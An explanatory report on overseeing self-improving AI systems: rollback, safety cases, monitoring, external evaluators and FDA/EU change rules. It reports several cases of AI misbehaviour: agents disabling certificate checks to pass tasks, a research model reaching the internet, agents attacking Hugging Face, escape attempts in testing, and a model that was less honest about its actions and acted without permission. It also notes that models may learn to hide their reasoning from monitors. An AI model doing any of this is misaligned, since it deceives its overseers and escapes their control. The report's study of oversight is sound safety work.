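A repair can cause further harm if the system performs it twice. In the RegenHarness design, each physical request has an identifier, and sending the same request again returns the existing record instead of starting a new action. The airline could use the same method to prevent a second refund when a program restarts halfway through a list.

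Later changes may depend on the bad one. Suppose the agent built its rebooking tool in April, and in May it added a prompt line telling itself to use the tool for every change of date. If staff remove only the tool, the prompt refers to something that no longer exists. Restoring the March version would fix that, but it would also remove every useful change made since then. It is probably safer to restore the March version and then reapply the useful changes one at a time, retesting each one because the original tests were run with the tool in place.

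A fault can also survive the deletion of a tool if the agent has copied it elsewhere. The agent may have saved successful rebookings to memory, written a skill based on them, or trained on the conversations, and deleting the tool removes none of these. After removing the copies they know about, staff should test whether the agent still tries to cancel a ticket whenever a customer asks to change a flight.

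### Faults that later versions inherit

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether further improvement would remove a fault without a rollback. They used the insecure instruction that Hyperagents and its successors inherited. It told agents to skip checking certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the genuine website. The harmful test tasks used servers with untrusted certificates, so agents could pass only by turning the check off.

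The researchers ran this attack on Hyperagents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted until they changed its prompt, which normally discourages changes designed for one benchmark. They then let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on different sets of tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

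| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original harmful tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The same tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks, with one added on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Tasks with valid certificates didn't remove the fault because an agent could pass them with certificate checking on or off. The general security tasks didn't remove it either. The added task didn't mention a secure connection, so it often failed to trigger the fault, and the agents passed it about half the time without changing.

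Only the tasks designed for this fault made a large difference, and they removed the cause completely only in Hyperagents. SICA kept a milder form of the instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes still used it. These results come from a single continued run for each system and set of tasks, but the pattern is consistent enough that waiting for a fault to disappear looks like a poor strategy.

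Review during the runs didn't stop the fault either. In SICA, three model reviewers examine each change. In one run, the improver described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a safer version. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained. An auditor who read the rejected and amended proposals could have found the problem, which is another reason to keep them.

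Rollback would probably have worked better, although Roesner and Kohno didn't test it. None of the original agents wrote insecure code in 15 attempts at a separate set of tasks. The instruction first appeared in the third generation of one Hyperagents run and the second generation of the other, so a good record would have shown a clean version to restore and the later versions to check.

After a rollback, the loop still has to select which version to improve next. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and had the models that produced them try to repair them over six generations. Fourteen programs were still unsafe at the end when the models edited the failed versions, but only one was when they edited the originals instead. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all its programs from either starting point. If the airline restarts from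 the original, it loses some accumulated improvements, but a weaker improver may never remove the fault by editing the faulty version.

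## What AI developers and regulators require in practice

The companies that build the largest models face the airline's problem on a much bigger scale, because AI does a growing share of the work on their next models. Human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

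In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much AI research AI performs, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last gap matters most for measuring self-improvement, because a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still get every important idea from its staff.

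Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security risk. These agents can reach a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later models.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Since September 2026, one company, Anthropic, has published some of the missing figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and monitors oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

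The first measure is the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and put 26% of its AI research at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

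The baseline is the company's own work six months earlier, and the company's work has probably changed since then. Suppose that in February people on a team led 100 experiments and AI led one more. If AI then makes small experiments so easy to run that the team adds 34, all led by AI, the AI-led share rises to 26% although people still lead 100. An index that gave more weight to important work would rise less. Neither measure alone shows whether the models are improving faster.

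Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they may share the errors of the system whose work they rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. An outside evaluator could test the ratings by having people classify a random sample of the same records and using the same rater for both months.

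People can read very little of the agents' work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Across more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per 1,000 transcripts, so people looked at roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

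A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. Anthropic could distinguish the two by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops.

### A test for doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable, also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate of progress.

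This requires comparing the current rate of progress with an earlier rate, which Anthropic can measure, and with the rate it would have achieved without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

The evaluation group METR examined both in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the project, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

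The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to summarise results from many benchmarks. The table compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
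| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The estimate of acceleration depends considerably on which models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can test only released models would have seen less acceleration.

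METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold. If progress has tripled, the figure would be 2.6. The data therefore don't show whether Anthropic has passed its own test, and people who have seen much of the evidence disagree. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the effect was "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

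METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one rival explanation. Much of the remaining evidence about AI's role comes from what staff say about their own work. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Overall progress has only about doubled, so these answers are a poor measure of it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey whose questions are hard to answer accurately.

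A swap test would give firmer evidence. Anthropic could have similar teams pursue the same research goal with the same computing power, some using last year's models and others using this year's. The test would be expensive, and with only a few teams, chance differences between them might obscure the result.

OpenAI has proposed a different yardstick. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, the company wants to base shared capability limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens that actually came next, it is

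$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Measuring it requires no human or AI judge. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It probably wouldn't capture most changes to a harness either, since these don't change the model's predictions. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

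### Safety cases before training continues

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

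The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the first guidelines ask of developers:

- AI agents and people check the training tasks for loopholes, and graders penalise models that exploit them.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level that blocks the run.
- Teams use models from the current run to attack the training environment, so that staff can find and close gaps.
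- Agents' transcripts go into storage that allows no later edits.
- A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

Another guideline bars automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning, because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. A monitor can still read the reasoning if its findings don't affect the reward. However, rejecting every model version the monitor flags could also favour versions that hide bad reasoning.

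The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of earlier training in which some graders had seen the reasoning. OpenAI argued that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Following the rule doesn't guarantee informative reasoning, since training on answers alone can also change the reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.

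The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central OpenAI service that gives every research task an identifier. Before a model produces output, the software running it requests permission from the service. If staff or a monitor has stopped the task, the service denies the request, and the task ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research models until it recovers, which is a sensible default when nobody can confirm that a run is safe.

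Detecting a problem may take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaced a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

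The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews are acceptance gates like the airline's, and the developer decides whether a model passes. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board can oversee them.

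OpenAI's December proposal would extend the idea to other companies. Each would have to show adequate safeguards before one of its models crossed an agreed capability limit, and the first limit would focus on monitorability. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

### Pauses and a scrapped release

OpenAI stopped or held back its own models several times in 2026. Only some of these decisions resembled a rollback.

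| What OpenAI stopped | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model trained for long tasks, by July | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Limited access after new tests, alignment work and closer monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks in the summer | The attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking ability | Training with stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
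| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | Training without internet access from 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests | A plan to reuse the base model for further training |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, which took that version out of use, as a rollback does. But it then changed the model and its surroundings before restoring access, so the new tests had to establish that the repair worked.

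The two training pauses protected people from further harm while engineers repaired the environment. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape, and it fixed the flaws they found (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the pause). Changing the environment doesn't alter a model's weights, so a model that had already learned to look for ways onto the internet would still have that tendency when training resumed. Removing it would take further training or a return to weights saved before the model learned it. To choose those weights, developers would first have to find out when the model learned it.

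OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The existing model, GPT-6 Astra, was the baseline and stayed in use, so customers never had the worse version and OpenAI had no effects outside the company to repair.

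Restarting from the base model is closer to rollback, because it discards the later training along with any faults that came from it. It resembles repairing an unsafe program by going back to the original instead of editing the failed version. It won't help if the fault lies in the base model, and a new run with the same tasks and graders could teach the same behavior again. In an ordinary rollback, by comparison, the developer restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

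Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was independent of any security incident. Such a delay gives safety research more time but doesn't change any existing version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If a developer writes the safety case, runs the tests and approves the result, outsiders must take most of the evidence on trust. Anthropic therefore plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

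In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, including whether training rewarded such behavior and whether monitors would detect it.

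In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets only the access its own assessment needs. That access might be enough to check a specific claim, but evaluators limited to it are less likely to find a problem that nobody suspected.

What the public learns depends on the terms of each agreement.

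| Evaluation | What the evaluators can publish | Control over redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | A report without most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could say so, and say whether its findings depended on it |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
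| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months from late 2026 | Two reports | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

The second evaluation was a pilot with one researcher from each group. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot showed that outsiders can find faults the developer has missed, but that a short evaluation can end before anyone has confirmed the fixes.

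Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the heavy redactions in METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but a second group of evaluators could check the work by reviewing the same evidence under the same confidentiality. The public would then have two independent assessments, even if it could never see the data.

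### Approving medical software's changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves it, the maker can carry out the planned changes without submitting the device again each time.

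The maker of software that marks possible strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it every few months on scans from new hospitals. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan for this retraining has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. It says whether the software will make them automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and the way updates reach users.
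3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

If a retrained version fails the tests in the protocol, the maker should record the failure and leave the current version in place. The device must also keep its intended use, so a plan to improve stroke detection wouldn't allow the software to start diagnosing tumours.

A plan is in effect an acceptance gate that a regulator reviews before the loop starts. It would suit a self-modifying system whose changes are narrow and easy to test, such as one that is regularly retrained by a fixed method. It would be a poor fit for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because nobody can describe in advance the tools its agents will invent. A system that rewrote its own improvement procedure would also depart from the protocol, and changing an approved plan generally requires a new submission.

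The law also guards against a drifting baseline. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Changes that the FDA never examined therefore can't become the standard for the next device.

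### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. This assessment checks them against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Under the EU AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial. The technical documentation must describe those changes and explain how the system will stay compliant.

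Suppose a recruitment system learns each month from recruiters' decisions. Its provider could specify the learning method, limits on differences in error rates between groups of applicants, and a test that every update must pass. Updates that met these specifications would need no new assessment. If the system gave itself access to applicants' social media accounts, the provider would probably need a new assessment, because the change was unplanned and could affect compliance with the rules on data and accuracy.

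Compliance is harder to judge when each change looks too small to affect it. A provider might make 50 unplanned prompt edits that each seem harmless, and never check whether together they break a requirement. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it decides whether its own changes count as substantial. An outside auditor would want a record of every change, including those the provider considered minor, and a comparison of the current system with the version that passed the original assessment.

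A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The airline's customer-service agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then, so Article 43(4) would not require a new assessment after the agent built its rebooking tool.

Neither legal model covers much of the work in laboratories where AI helps to build its successors. The FDA reviews medical devices, and the EU Act excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both these rules and California's law on frontier AI. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. A research agent that never left the company would be covered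 because of that risk, regardless of how much it had changed the next model.
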